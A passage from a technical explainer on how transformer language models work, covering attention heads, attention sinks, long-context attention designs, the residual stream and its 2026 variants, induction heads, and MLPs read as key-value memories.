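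A previous-token head takes most of its information from the previous token, whatever that token is. At "York" in "the Duke of York", it would copy information from "of", and the "in New York" neuron would stay off.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues (2021) simplified this account by multiplying out the matrices. If we leave out the scaling, the head's scores and output are:

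$$s_{ij} = x_i \,(W_Q W_K^{T})\, x_j^{T} \qquad\qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j \,(W_V W_O)$$

A head therefore has two jobs, each with its own matrix. The query-key matrix $W_Q W_K^{T}$ determines where it looks, and the output-value matrix $W_V W_O$ determines what it copies from there. Queries, keys and values are just intermediate results that make the computation cheaper. In Llama 3.1 8B, either product would have 16.8 million entries, while its two factors have about 1 million between them. (Rotary embedding inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^{T}$, so there is in effect a different query-key matrix for each distance.)

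The current token can affect how much the head copies from "New", but not what it copies. Elhage and colleagues found that this leads to errors in small models with one attention layer and no MLPs. If a head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". If a head attends to "New" from both "York" and "Zealand", and copying from "New" raises the logit of "City", then the head also makes "New Zealand City" more likely, and something else in the model has to correct this.

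Suppose we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. The weights 0.02, 0.94 and 0.05 are then constants, so the head only computes a weighted sum and a matrix multiplication, which are both linear. Apart from some rescaling between layers, a deep stack of such heads is also linear. Like an MLP without its activation function, it can't respond specifically to the combination "New York".

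So attention can gather the two facts at one position, and the nonlinear work of combining them falls mostly to the MLP that follows. "Mostly" is needed because real patterns are not fixed. Each score multiplies two token vectors together, and softmax is itself nonlinear. In fact, the weight on a token is a sigmoid of its score minus a threshold set by the competing tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \sigma\Big(s_{ij} - \ln \sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_{ik}}\Big)$$

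In the example, the threshold for "New" is 1.31, so its weight is $\sigma(4 - 1.31) = 0.94$. If its score fell to 0, its weight would be 0.21. A head whose query-key matrix matches "York" with "New" could therefore detect the combination without any neuron. But it would still have the "New Zealand City" problem if it also matched "Zealand" with "New".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

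Attention weights are easy to display as a heat map over the text, but the highlighted words may not be the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in recurrent networks with an attention step, most of them text classifiers. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

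Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the output. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure (how much the output responds to a small change in each word) was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same result.

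Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for such weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation, so attention may offer "an explanation; not the explanation". Some of the tasks were also poor tests of attention. On two news datasets, the classifier did almost as well with equal weights on every word.

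Their most informative experiment passed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. In the table, higher scores are better, and the "adversarial" weights come from a model trained to make similar predictions with different weights:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
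| Original attention weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that they explain a particular prediction. On the anemia records, the adversarial weights did equally well. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, later ran human studies on tasks where the weights do agree with other importance measures. They concluded that attention still fails as an explanation, but they measured people's trust in the model rather than whether the weights explain its predictions.

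In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention weights in language models directly by raising the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. This increased the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. Retrieval from context did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and it may have got worse in a 3-billion-parameter one. I wouldn't read too much into this, since the intervention was crude. In the smaller Llama model, the average attention weight rose only from 0.011 to 0.014, and they confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens.

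The division between the query-key and output-value matrices helps to explain these results. An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a position, but not what it copies from there or what later layers do with it. After the first few layers, the vector at a position also contains information about other words. The vector at "York", for example, contains information about "New", so a head that attends only to "York" may be passing on information about "New". Jain and Wallace suspected a similar problem in their recurrent networks, and their data support this. When each vector depended on a single word, the correlation on movie reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. An attention pattern is therefore a good source of hypotheses about a head, but testing them requires an intervention such as ablation.

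### Heads that park their weight on the first token

A large weight can also mean that a head is doing almost nothing. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the token that marks the start of the text in a typical prompt. Such a token is called an attention sink, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023).

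The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. It can come close by putting its weight on a token with a very small value vector. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head takes information from it. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

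Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop the tokens' vectors from blending together over many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the marker. That fits their argument, although removing the marker may also disturb the model in other ways.

There are several theories of attention sinks, and more than one may be right. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, but finds that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the first token can also carry global information that affects the output.

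A gate that can shrink a head's output to almost zero can make attention sinks unnecessary. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that gates cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in an earlier experiment with a 15-billion-parameter model. They could not reproduce this in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters.

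### Attention over a million tokens

With the standard design, a model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens and score them all for each new token. This takes a great deal of memory and computation at a million tokens, the context length that both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 support.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that interleaves two kinds of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges the entries of every few tokens into one. A small network called an indexer then scores the merged entries, and the heads use only the top $k$. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry and uses all the entries. Both also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much storage as its predecessor, V3.2.

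"New" is right before "York", so it falls within the window and the example still works. But for distant text, each attention weight now applies to a block of tokens rather than to a single token. The same merged vector also serves as both key and value, so where a head attends and what it copies are no longer as separate as in the 2021 account. Making a head linear would now require fixing the indexer's selection and the merging weights as well as the attention pattern.

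V4 also gives each head a learned number $z'$ and adds $e^{z'}$ to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. If $z'$ were 2 in the example, the weight on "New" would be 0.83 instead of 0.94. If "New" scored 0, the three weights would add up to only 0.39. This doesn't necessarily get rid of sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test of a similar method, several heads still put much of their weight on the first token.

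Kimi K3 departs further from the standard design. According to Kimi, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. In the simplest form of linear attention, a head stores no list of earlier tokens, only a matrix $S$ of fixed size, to which it adds each new token's key and value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{T} v_t \qquad\qquad q_t S_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

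The right-hand side is attention without the softmax. The weights are plain dot products, so they can be negative, and raising one doesn't lower the others. With scores of 0, 4 and 1, "New" would get a weight of 4 regardless of what else was in the text. "Linear" refers to the amount of computation, which grows in proportion to the text's length. The output is still a product of a query, a key and a value, so it is linear in the values only if the queries and keys are held fixed.

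*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that linear attention is equivalent to a kind of recurrent network, so K3 partly brings back the recurrence that the transformer removed in 2017, along with the problem of fitting a long text into a fixed space. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention manages this space partly by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Before storing a value, it also looks up what the memory already returns for that key and writes only the difference, so new information replaces old information instead of being added to it. The fading also indicates how long ago a token occurred, and K3 has no other position encoding.

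K3's other 24 layers use full softmax attention with an output gate. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports that the share of full-attention layers mainly affects how well a model recalls details from earlier in the text and has little effect on its average prediction loss, which is a reason to keep some of these layers. Raschka notes that the 24 layers became sparse in K3.1 Pro. An indexer now selects up to 2,048 positions for each token to attend to, and it can still select the skipped positions for later tokens.

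## The residual stream: layers that add to a shared vector, 2015 to 2026

The model adds the output of each attention head or neuron to the token's existing vector, and the next step works from the sum. This addition is called a residual connection, and it began as a way to train deep image-recognition networks.

Before 2015, adding layers to an image network beyond a certain depth made its results worse, even on its own training images. This was odd, because the extra layers could have done no harm by simply copying their input. He, Zhang and colleagues solved the problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) by adding each block's input to its output:

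$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The function $f_l$ then only has to learn the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output. If the best output is the input unchanged, training can push $f_l$ toward zero, which is easier than getting a stack of nonlinear layers to reproduce its input. The deepest network they tested on the ImageNet images had 152 layers, eight times as many as the earlier VGG networks.

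*Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, shows how the addition also helps gradient descent. The gradient that reaches step $l$ is the gradient at the end of the network times one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_L} \prod_{j=l}^{L-1}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

Without the addition, each step's derivative would lack the identity matrix $I$. If each of the 64 steps in Llama 3.1 8B (32 attention and 32 MLP) then passed back 90% of the gradient, only about 0.1% would reach the start. With the addition, expanding the product of the derivatives always gives a term equal to $I$, so part of the gradient reaches every step undiminished.

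### What each step reads and adds

The transformer adopted residual connections in 2017. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues turned them into a way of reading the model. They called the running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries everything that the layers exchange. For the token at position $i$, one layer makes two updates:

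$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, N(x_j)\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

$$x_i'' = x_i' + \sum_n a_n\, o_n$$

$N$ is a normalisation step, $A^h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, and $o_n$ is that neuron's output weights, a vector as long as the stream. Heads and neurons both read the stream by a linear map (a matrix for a head, one or two dot products for a neuron) and write to it by adding a vector. The nonlinear parts, softmax and the activation function, lie between reading and writing. The layers apply no nonlinear function to the stream itself, which is unusual. Even the image networks of 2015 applied an activation function to the sum.

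The final vector is therefore a sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, its terms are the token's embedding, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 458,752 neurons.

Normalisation complicates this a little. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root of its mean squared entry and then multiplies each entry by a learned number $\gamma_k$:

$$N(x)_k = \gamma_k\, \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_m x_m^2}}$$

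The 2017 transformer normalised the stream after every addition. Most current models normalise only the copy of the stream that each step reads, an arrangement called PreNorm. Since $\gamma$ is fixed after training, one can merge it into the next matrix. The divisor differs for every token and depends on the whole vector, so dividing by it is not a linear operation. Elhage and colleagues treat this division as a variable scaling and leave it out of their analysis. For a single run of the model, one can record the divisors and hold them fixed, as one can with attention patterns.

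With PreNorm, the stream tends to grow as layers add their outputs, but each step reads a copy rescaled to a standard size. An output of the same size therefore counts for less in a late layer than in an early one. *Attention Residuals* calls this dilution and reports that later layers learn larger and larger outputs to compensate. This may partly explain why typical neuron activations in Qwen 3 grow so much from early to late layers.

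### "City" or "Minster"

In the "in New York" example, the embedding at the last position supplies 1 unit of "the current token is 'York'", and the previous-token head adds 0.94 units of "the previous token is 'New'". The ungated neuron reads both and computes $1 + 0.94 - 1.5 = 0.44$, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

The neuron then adds 0.44 times its output weights to the stream. Suppose the dot product of those output weights with the unembedding column for "City" is 5. Then the neuron raises the logit of "City" by $0.44 \times 5 = 2.2$, which multiplies the odds of "City" by $e^{2.2}$, or about 9. This would raise the probability of "City" from 5% to 32% if the neuron didn't change the other logits. In "the cathedral in York", the neuron computes $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

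Other components contribute as well. With some made-up numbers for them, the logits of two candidate tokens after "in New York" could be:

| Contribution | "City" | "Minster" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "York" | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Head's copy of "New", read directly by the unembedding | 0.3 | 0 |
| "in New York" neuron | 2.2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1.5 |

"City" is $e^{2}$, or about 7, times as probable as "Minster". After "the cathedral in York", only the first row still applies, ignoring anything the head's copy of "in" might add, so "Minster" is more probable.

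This assumes that the final normalisation divides by 1. If the rest of the stream were large enough to make the divisor 2, the neuron would add only 1.1 to the logit and multiply the odds by 3. A neuron's effect on a logit therefore depends on everything else in the vector, even though its output is just one term in a sum.

### Following separate paths through the model

In the table, ablating the head would cost "City" 2.5, not 0.3, because the neuron would also shut off. The head affects the logit along two paths, one straight to the unembedding and one through the neuron. Elhage and colleagues made such paths their unit of analysis, beginning with a model that has one attention layer and no MLPs. Let $T$ have one row per position, with a 1 in the column of that position's token and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out normalisation and position, the logits are:

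$$\text{logits} = T\,W_E W_U + \sum_h A^h\, T\, W_E W_V^h W_O^h W_U$$

The first term is the direct path, on which a token's embedding $W_E$ goes to the unembedding $W_U$ without passing through any layer. Like the zero-layer transformer, it can only express two-word statistics. Every transformer with an ordinary residual stream has this term. In larger models, it often seems to cover word pairs that don't follow from general grammatical rules.

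Each remaining term corresponds to one head and involves an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. For example, when "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token was "K", one head raised the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". Most heads mainly copied earlier text. If "Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token was "R", a head would raise the logit of "alph". By one rough measure, 10 of the 12 heads in such a model were copying heads.

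This makes the small model's arithmetic transparent but not easy to take in, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix that relates copied tokens to predicted ones has 2.5 billion entries for each head. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model this way to understanding a large database.

Multiplying out two layers gives a third kind of term, in which one head copies what another head has already copied. Two previous-token heads in a row would bring information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. For 32 layers of 32 heads, the total number of paths is $33^{32}$, or about $4 \times 10^{48}$, before counting any MLPs.

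Nobody can list that many paths, so it matters whether the long ones do much. To find out for a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues ran it with recorded attention patterns and controlled what each head could read:

1. They kept all head outputs out of the stream, which left only the direct path, and saved what each head would have written.
2. They ran the model again and added those saved outputs, so that each head contributed but none built on another.
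3. They saved the new outputs and repeated the procedure, which let in pairs of heads.

Pairs improved the loss only slightly. That was one small model, however, and they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

### Connections between distant layers

Because outputs stay in the stream, a neuron in layer 30 can read what a neuron in layer 2 wrote. The strength of this connection is the dot product of the early neuron's output weights with the late neuron's input weights. For whole layers, it is a product of matrices:

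$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_{\text{out}}^{(2)}\, W_{\text{in}}^{(30)}$$

The model doesn't store these virtual weights, but anyone can compute them from its parameters and see what a component connects to without running the model on any text. They cover only direct connections, so they miss any effect the early neuron has on the late one through heads and neurons in the 27 layers between them.

The residual stream has too few dimensions to keep every component's output separate. By the halfway point of Llama 3.1 8B, 229,376 neurons can have written to its 4,096 dimensions, or 56 neurons per dimension. Attention heads avoid some interference by reading and writing in subspaces of 128 dimensions. But the neurons can't all write in directions perpendicular to one another, so many of their outputs must overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

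A component's output stays in the stream unless another component cancels it. Suppose an early layer has added $3v$ to the stream, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. A later ReLU neuron with input weights $v$, output weights $-v$ and no bias has an activation of 3 and adds $-3v$, which erases what the early layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and heads that attend to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read. They suggested that these neurons and heads perform memory management, but the same weights could instead delete something only in particular circumstances, as part of the computation.

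### Induction heads: two layers that continue a repeated sequence

Their best-known result is about heads that cooperate across layers. Suppose a text mentions an invented town, New Quenby, and later has the word "New" again. From general statistics, "York" is the likely next token. A model that has picked up the town's name from the prompt should predict "Quenby", and two heads are enough for this (treating "Quenby" as one token):

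1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Quenby" copies "New" from the position before it. The vector at "Quenby" now also contains "the previous token is 'New'".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "New" forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from what the early head wrote, so the query matches positions whose previous token was "New".
3. The best match is "Quenby", so the induction head puts most of its weight there.
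4. It copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Quenby".

The equation for the attention score shows where the early head comes in. Let $e_j$ be the embedding at position $j$, and suppose the early head puts all its weight on the previous token. Then the vector at $j$ is $e_j + e_{j-1}W_{OV}$, and the induction head's score is

$$s_{ij} = e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^{T} + e_i W_{QK}\,(e_{j-1} W_{OV})^{T}$$

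Only the second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. A model with a single attention layer doesn't have this term, so it can't look up what followed the current word last time, though it can raise the probability of words that occurred earlier.

When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads put their weight on the opening marker and do almost nothing, like the attention sinks of later models. Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are useless. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. The matrices also had the properties that matching and copying require. But a software bug had made the circuit look simpler than it was. In the corrected analysis, two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several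 tokens.

Induction heads may explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without changing its parameters. In a 2022 follow-up, the same group found that these heads form during a short stretch of training in which models also get much better at using earlier text. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of this ability, but for large models the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together. A note the group added in February 2023 lists several replications and cites work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that a repeated mechanism of this kind can fit a linear model to examples in the prompt.

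This is strong evidence that induction heads exist and continue repeated sequences, but weaker evidence that they explain in-context learning in general, because working out a new task from a few examples takes more than finding an earlier copy of the current word.

### What the 2021 account left out

The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs. They called the missing MLPs "a major weakness of our work". Because MLPs hold most of a model's parameters and many attention heads interact with them, one could understand less than a third of the parameters by studying attention alone.

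The mathematics extends easily to neurons. In a one-layer model, a neuron's input is again a direct term plus one term per head, which is where the sum $1 + 0.94 - 1.5$ came from. A neuron in the last layer has a linear effect on the logits, apart from normalisation. Elhage and colleagues found it harder to say what the neurons respond to. Neurons about 5% of the way through a model often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, but they could rarely form a hypothesis about the others. To understand more, they would need "individually interpretable neurons, which we've had limited success finding".

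### DeepSeek-V4: several streams side by side

For years, new models changed their attention and MLPs but kept the plain addition between layers. In 2026, two of the largest open models replaced it. *Attention Residuals* argues that plain addition gives every step the same sum, even if a different mixture would suit it better, and that later layers can't separately recover the earlier outputs blended into that sum.

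The design in *DeepSeek-V4* is called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Each token has $n$ streams instead of one, stored as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. An attention or MLP step $F_l$ updates them like this:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

- $A_l$ holds $n$ weights between 0 and 1, which combine the streams into one vector for the step to read.
- $C_l$ holds $n$ weights between 0 and 2, which determine how much of the output goes to each stream.
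- $B_l$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that mixes the streams.

The model computes all three from the current streams, so they differ from token to token. The heads and neurons inside $F_l$ still work with a vector of the usual length. An earlier version let $B_l$ be any matrix, which often made training unstable in deep models. In V4, the entries of $B_l$ can't be negative, and every row and column must add up to 1 (a 20-round procedure approximates this). Mixing can therefore average the streams but not amplify them.

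Suppose there are two streams, and the previous-token head writes its 0.94 units of "New" to them with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The streams receive 1.41 and 0.47. If the next step's $B$ keeps 90% of each stream and moves 10% to the other, they then hold 1.32 and 0.56. The total is still 1.88, because the columns of $B$ add up to 1. A later step that reads the streams with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.90 units of "New". If those weights were swapped, it would get 0.60.

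Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, asked whether the streams do different jobs. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two of the streams to zero at one layer, and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones. Then they restored one of the two and measured how much of the damage this undid. The table gives averages over all layers:

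| Streams set to zero | Damage undone by restoring the lower-numbered stream | By restoring the higher-numbered stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Restoring either stream of a pair could undo more than half of the damage, so the streams carry much of the same information. Ablating only one stream would therefore understate how much the model relies on the information in it. Still, the streams are not interchangeable. Stream 1 was always the less useful of its pair to restore, even though its contents looked fairly similar to those of stream 3. It is unclear whether these results hold for V4, because the test model was weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, and zeroing half of the streams is a drastic intervention.

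Mixing between streams may not be necessary. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 15 billion parameters and got a loss of 1.678 with ordinary residual connections, 1.659 with mHC, and 1.660 with mHC without the mixing. Most of the benefit seems to come from the learned weights for reading from and writing to the streams. Without mixing, each stream is again a running sum to which every step adds a weighted copy of its output. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4 preview already uses this simpler version.

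### Kimi K3: choosing among earlier outputs

Kimi K3 takes the other route. Attention Residuals keeps the earlier outputs apart and lets each step form its own weighted average of them. Let $v_0$ be the token's embedding and $v_i$ the output of step $i$. The input to step $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i \qquad\qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{e^{\,w_l \cdot N(v_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} e^{\,w_l \cdot N(v_j)}}$$

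This is softmax attention over depth instead of over the text. The query $w_l$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token, but the keys depend on the token, so the weights do too. Normalising the keys prevents a step from getting a large weight just because its output is large.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a big model, so K3 uses a block version. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and each step takes its weighted average over the embedding, the finished blocks and the current block so far. The Kimi Team found that about eight blocks give most of the benefit.

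In the Kimi Team's tests, the block version reached the same loss as ordinary residual connections with a fifth less computation. In a 48-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 36.9 to 44.4, though most other gains were a point or two. Raschka calls the improvements consistent but modest, and puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two new designs directly in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* and found them close, with Attention Residuals slightly ahead. Other models also use the Kimi design, including *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

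In a 16-layer test model, each step put most of its learned weight on the output just before it. The embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention steps, while MLP steps relied more on recent outputs. A few steps also drew on much earlier outputs. The Kimi Team also tried using separate weights for different parts of the vector, but this increased the loss.

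### Which parts of the 2021 picture still hold

All three designs fit one formula. If $v_k$ is the output of step $k$, then step $l$ reads

$$h_l = \sum_{k<l} c_{k \to l}\, v_k$$

In an ordinary residual stream, every $c$ is 1. In Attention Residuals, $c$ is the weight $\alpha$. In mHC, it is the product $A_l B_{l-1} \cdots B_{k+1} C_k$, which also comes to a single number. (The embedding fits in as $v_0$.)

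Heads and neurons therefore still read through linear maps and write by adding vectors, and the final vector is still a sum of their outputs, though now weighted. The direct path from embedding to logits also remains, with its own weight. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) proves that rotating the whole space of an Attention Residuals model, along with its matrices, still leaves every prediction unchanged. So the new design doesn't give the stream a privileged basis (a set of axes that the architecture singles out).

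Virtual weights change more. Apart from normalisation, the parameters alone used to determine how strongly a late neuron reads an early one. Now that strength is multiplied by $c$, which depends on the text. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the layer with the "in New York" neuron gives "York" a weight of 1 and the head's output a weight of 0.5. The neuron computes $1 + 0.47 - 1.5 = -0.03$ and stays off, although both words are present and the parameters of the head and the neuron are unchanged.

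Attention Residuals also change how a layer removes an earlier output. In an ordinary residual stream, a component has to write the output's negative. With Attention Residuals, a step can give the output a weight near zero, and a later step can still use it. The formula suggests this should reduce the need for neurons that erase, but the Kimi Team did not test that.

Path expansion still works for a single run if one records the values of $c$ and holds them fixed along with the attention patterns and the normalisation. Peng and colleagues held the mixing weights fixed in this way in their ablations. Otherwise, removing one output could also change the weights on all the others, and the experiment would measure both effects at once.

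## MLPs read as a memory of patterns and predictions, 2020 to 2026

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues could describe exactly how a neuron adds to the residual stream, but not what most neurons respond to. Geva, Schuster and colleagues had proposed a general answer in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020): each neuron is an entry in a memory. Its input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. The "in New York" neuron fits this description well. Its key matches "York" preceded by "New", and its value raises the logit of "City".

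### An MLP as attention over fixed memories

Let $k_n$ be the input weights of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ its output weights. Without biases, an ungated MLP and a key-value memory are almost the same formula:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n f(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n \qquad\qquad \text{memory}(x) = \sum_n \frac{e^{x \cdot k_n}}{\sum_m e^{x \cdot k_m}}\, v_n$$

The formula on the right is softmax attention with $x$ as the query. The keys and values are parameters here, whereas an attention head computes them from the tokens in the text. The MLP has an activation function in place of the softmax, so its entries don't compete. If three keys have match scores of 2, 1 and −1, softmax gives them weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0, and a strong match elsewhere in the layer would not change these numbers. An MLP can therefore retrieve many entries at full strength at once. (A gated neuron has two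 keys, one for each of its readings.)

The resemblance itself was not new. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, credit it to the inventors of the transformer, and note that other researchers had already merged MLPs into attention in 2019. They also show how little the algebra proves. Gradient descent builds a weight matrix by adding up products of training inputs $x_t$ and error signals $e_t$, so the output of any linear layer is

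$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

where $W_0$ holds the random starting weights. In this sense every linear layer is a key-value memory of its own training, including the ones inside attention heads. The interesting claim is that a person can make sense of the keys and values in an MLP, and that takes experiments.

### What the keys match

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. Some examples:

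| Layer | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, and ends with "base" or "bases" |
| 13 | Ends partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7" |
| 16 | Is about TV shows |

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, more of them concerned the topic. A second test on 1,600 neurons supported this. Deleting the last token of a text changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

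The study covered only each neuron's strongest activations, with one annotator per neuron, and reported no comparison with randomly chosen texts. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a key often matches more than one pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 5 responded to "press" in both "press a button" and "press conference".

### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues read a value by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding, as if those weights were the model's final vector. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 on the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

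That is far above chance, but more than 96% of neurons still had no match. The test is strict, because a value could favour several sensible words without ranking the actual next token first. Values in early layers may also serve as input to later layers, in which case the unembedding is the wrong tool for interpreting them. In one of the clearest cases, a neuron's value favoured "part", which was the next token in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, such as one that ended in "owing in large".

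An MLP usually combines many entries, however, rather than looking up just one. For a typical token, 10–50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. This can happen because the layer adds the neurons' values together. Suppose that after "in New York" one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "City" and 2 to "Times", and another adds 3 to "Post" and 2 to "Times". The totals are 4 for "Times" and 3 each for "City" and "Post", so "Times" ranks first even though it is neither neuron's top token.

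### From next tokens to concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues moved from single tokens to groups of tokens in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). They split each MLP's output into one vector per neuron and listed the tokens whose scores each vector raised most. The tokens in a list often shared a theme, so the researchers described the neuron as promoting a concept. They also cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost half by strengthening a few neurons that promote harmless words.

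Whether an MLP promotes some tokens or suppresses others is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, wrote down the weights of an MLP that is literally a table of word pairs. It has one neuron for each token $t$, whose key is the embedding of $t$ and whose value is

$$v_t = \sum_u \ln P(u \mid t)\; U_u$$

$P(u \mid t)$ is how often token $u$ follows $t$ in the training text, and $U_u$ is the unembedding column of $u$. If these columns are nearly at right angles, the neuron for "New" adds about $\ln P(u \mid \text{New})$ to the logit of every token $u$. A token that follows "New" 10% of the time gets −2.3, and a rarer one gets a lower number. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so this MLP can only lower logits. Since predictions depend only on the differences between logits, lowering every logit except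 the one for "York" has the same effect as raising the logit for "York".

Their construction proves that an MLP can hold such a table, but it doesn't show that training produces one. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs MLPs that store facts very efficiently and still work inside a transformer. Its analysis also leaves out trained language models, covering only constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer.

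### How a model recalls a fact

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the model has to combine a subject (the Space Needle) with a relation (being in a city), so a word pair is not enough.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for recalling facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For each fact, they identified the few neurons whose activations contributed most to the probability of the right answer. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered that probability by about 30% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by a similar amount.

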